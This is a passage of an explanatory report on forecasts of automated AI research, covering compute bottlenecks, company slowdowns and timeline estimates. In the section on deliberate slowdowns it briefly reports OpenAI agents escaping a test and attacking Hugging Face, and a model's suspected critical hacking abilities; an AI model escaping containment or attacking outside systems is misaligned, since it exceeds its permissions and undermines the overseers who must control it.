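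The loop may accelerate progress while the second step still uses a lot of compute, then weaken as the first step comes to dominate. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

Another spurt of progress can start if agents learn to improve the step that is limiting it. That may take a while, because the hardest steps for agents are often those that take a lot of time and compute to test. An agent can find out within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but it may need a large training run to find out whether a new architecture is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect bigger gains at first from running models more efficiently and from getting more out of existing models through better prompts and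 tools.

Whole abilities can also improve at different rates. Better algorithms could keep strengthening the narrow skills that the feedback loop needs while adding less and less to broader ones, such as managing a project or dealing with customers, if those depend on data that is hard to collect.

There are already signs of such a split. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that the agents were much weaker on other work. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solving ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. People had chosen those problems, and the answers were comparatively easy to check.

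An acceleration confined to narrow skills could eventually stall if the next major method requires a kind of judgement that the loop doesn't strengthen. But it could also overcome that obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples during use, which would help with almost everything.

### Do better methods need bigger runs?

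Most estimates of a self-sustaining acceleration assume that better algorithms are as useful as more training compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. If most improvements are like this, a company with a fixed number of chips will gain less and less from new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

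where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows as well. Automated researchers could then invent superb methods that no available training run was large enough to use.

Efficiency gains do not depend entirely on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale, compared with 2.5 at the frontier. Researchers may also have favoured methods that suit large runs because they expected larger runs every year. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work without larger runs, as university researchers with small budgets do now. No one has tried this with automated researchers, so it is unclear how many such methods exist.

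Larger runs need money, electricity and data centre sites. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. More capable AI could also make chips more expensive to use. Clark summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a chip able to do a software engineer's job should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. A company would then give up a great deal of revenue for every chip it kept for experiments, although revenue from its other chips could pay for new ones.

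Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons by assuming that the two growth rates stay proportional. If compute took twice as long to double, so would time horizons, and a doubling that now takes 131 days would take 262. This assumption is pessimistic if labour can substitute for compute, because agents could then make up for some of the experiments that the slowdown prevented.

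Data could also run short. Filtering bad pages out of web text probably gives companies a one-time gain. The supply of tasks for reinforcement learning can keep growing, but building good graders still takes expert work. Data is therefore more likely to slow progress in subjects where answers are hard to check than in programming.

### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, after its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 20 July it had also shut down part of its training infrastructure, which it restored with tighter restrictions. RL compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. For most of the following two and a half weeks, OpenAI used RL runs on Astra, its newest class of model, mainly to test the new safeguards.

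A separate restriction on 7 August had much less effect on the total. OpenAI had found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it confined work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. The other models must therefore have been using nearly three times as much compute as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

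OpenAI may have lost more than 2 per cent of its progress, because researchers had presumably put Astra on the work where they thought it would be most useful, and the replacement projects may have been worth less. But a rule that restricts one model leaves the company with the same chips and staff, which it will use for other work.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

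The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The group itself favours slowing down, and in July Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

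A simple calculation, which is not the project's, shows how a six-week delay can set progress back by only a few days. While the large run waits, researchers keep improving their methods. If efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 14 per cent in six weeks, so the run starts later but gets more out of each chip. The main loss is that researchers work without the new model for longer. If it would have made them 6 per cent faster, they lose about two and a half days of work, at the current pace, over the 42 days.

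By the same reasoning, delays would matter more as models did more of the research. If the new model would have made research 50 per cent faster, the same six-week delay would set the company back by 21 days of work. A pause that also stopped small experiments and research on methods would set it back further, because the company would have made less progress by the time it resumed.

Rivals also keep working when one company pauses, so the first dangerous model may arrive hardly any later. In a statement that Clark reproduces, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research across the whole frontier. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement before the company's own delay.

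## How soon do forecasters expect AI research to be automated?

People who forecast "automated AI research" may mean the date when AI can do most research tasks, the date when it can build its successor without people, or how much progress then speeds up. For example, agents might do 95 per cent of a company's research tasks in 2027 but need people for the rest until 2031, and even then progress might only double in speed.

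### When AI could do most of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

OpenAI aims to have what it calls a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It kept that goal in September, when it announced that it had built its automated research intern. The term "true automated AI researcher" leaves unclear how much direction people would still give. The target also doesn't show how likely OpenAI thinks it is to succeed, since companies also set targets to motivate staff and attract investors.

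The latest date, around 2032, comes from a METR research note that the Longterm Wiki had summarised by February 2026. METR used a deliberately simple model to predict when AI would do about 99 per cent of AI research and development. It published the note before most of the evidence of faster progress at Anthropic appeared.

### When AI could build its successor

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He gave 30 per cent for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. The essay describes the event both as an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" and as a frontier model that can autonomously train a successor. The second could happen first, because a model might manage a training run without having devised the methods.

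Clark thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. Part of his evidence is PostTrainBench, a test in which agents fine-tune small open models. By April the best agents' models scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions tuned by human researchers. He doubts that AI research will be automated in 2027, because research also seems to need some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. If it has not been automated by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people must invent a way around.

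### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved the most. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was their most likely year, but their median dates were later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) made the median for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because the group had changed its model and less because of new data.

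The forecast dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, though people might still add something to a mixed team. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher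 only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. Simple extrapolations from the new evidence put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a slower pace in May.

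The methods are not independent, so their apparent agreement is weaker evidence. METR's estimate, the staff's reports of their own productivity and the record of which tasks Claude leads all come from Anthropic. If these sources exaggerate the trend, several of the dates are too early. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

Short deliberate delays would not change these dates much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest forecasting model to estimate the effect of waiting before using each new frontier model for research. They estimated that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if other companies adopted it too, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months.

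### How much progress might speed up

In a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. This meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

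This threshold is very demanding. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year in the earlier period, as the estimates for pretraining imply, it would have to grow 3,375-fold a year (15³) to meet the threshold. If training compute kept growing 5-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow 675-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

The participants also considered a world in which AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The two groups nearly agreed here, with a median of 20.5 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters, but they disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap. With only 18 participants, one or two people could shift these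 medians noticeably.

In its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the company's progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica notes. But the assessment can't settle the question, because it covers one company and compares that company's progress with a later period.

### Which forecasts can already be scored?

Most of the forecasts above are still unresolved. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its September 2026 target for a research intern, and Clark has so far been right about 2026. The last two-year period that could count in METR's pilot starts in January 2027. It may never be clear whether some predictions were right, because automation is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and will happen mostly out of public view, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues.

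Forecasts about AI's abilities and revenue are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many of them, including his own, with what happened:

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
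| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

People who follow AI for a living made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called this prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or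 employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record on AI's boost to research, the part of its forecast that matters most here. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. But the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the score mainly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centre construction. AI's boost to research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the same boost five months ahead of the scenario. The change probably reflects both extremely fast growth in those nine months and the lack of a good way to measure the boost.

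### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because people can't tell in advance which ideas those will be. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed the question expected current scaling trends to continue until AI matched human AI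 researchers. Yet 16 of the 25 expressed some doubt about explosive growth.

Field and colleagues also asked which milestones would change people's minds. Eight interviewees named coding ability, and several of them cited METR's time horizons. One company researcher assumed that horizons double every four months and that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, which would mean reaching it in spring 2027. Another wanted to see a system train a model with 7 billion weights almost entirely by itself. A third wanted AI to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion weights.

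A-Evolve-Training has since come close to the last two milestones, though it did no pretraining and mainly adjusted an existing recipe. Others look further off. One interviewee's milestone was a tenfold boost to researchers' productivity, but Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold boost in March 2026. Another interviewee wanted models to get better at evaluating research ideas in unfamiliar fields, but on TASTE the best model agreed with experts only 60 per cent of the time.

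The sample was not random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues found ten of them through contacts and recommendations. People who don't take the subject seriously were probably less likely to agree to discuss it for an hour.

### Why the same evidence convinces one expert and not another

After Anthropic published its 26 per cent figure, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told reporters that AI research was getting closer and closer to full autonomy. In the same ABC News article, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said that models had helped write their successors' code for years, and that attempts to have AI improve AI had brought minor gains rather than big creative leaps.

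At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants often talked past each other in this way because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, so capabilities level off.
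- **Bottleneck:** AI speeds up some tasks, and those it can't do set the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

A rise in the share of tasks that AI leads is consistent with all four. People who expect an explosion will take it as a sign that the remaining tasks will soon follow, while those who expect a bottleneck can reply that companies automated the tasks that were easiest to specify and check, so faster progress on those only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain why contrary evidence is temporary. The most informative data may also come late, since AI might show little skill at setting research strategy until shortly before full automation.

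The forecasting pilot gives some reason to be more hopeful, because it found at least one result that would change sceptics' estimates. The superforecasters more than doubled theirs when they assumed that agents had succeeded on month-long projects. Agents can't do this yet, judging by the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

The workshop may also help explain why the pilot's two groups disagreed so much about the effects on society. Some participants thought it was obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected such AI to need costly new data in each field, or slow trial and error in the physical world.

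### How much weight do insiders deserve?

Company researchers can use new models before the public, and they see evidence that outsiders may never get. METR, for example, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative at Anthropic. One of Field's interviewees said people inside the labs had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false.

But the interviewees also pointed out that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics are under pressure too. One interviewee said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

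Some of what insiders say is awkward for their employers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees asked for ways to pace AI research and wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress. Although a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also work as advertising, a company that only wanted to impress investors would have easier ways to do it.

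The best way to judge these forecasts is by the forecasters' track records. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher was 18 months away when the company repeated it in September. If the same ratio held, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This adjustment is crude, and Todd's comparison covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favours forecasters who are always bullish.

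Insiders have therefore earned more trust than superforecasters on what AI will be able to do within a year or two. But the insiders' record is a much weaker guide to how much progress would accelerate after full automation, because nobody, including them, has seen that happen.
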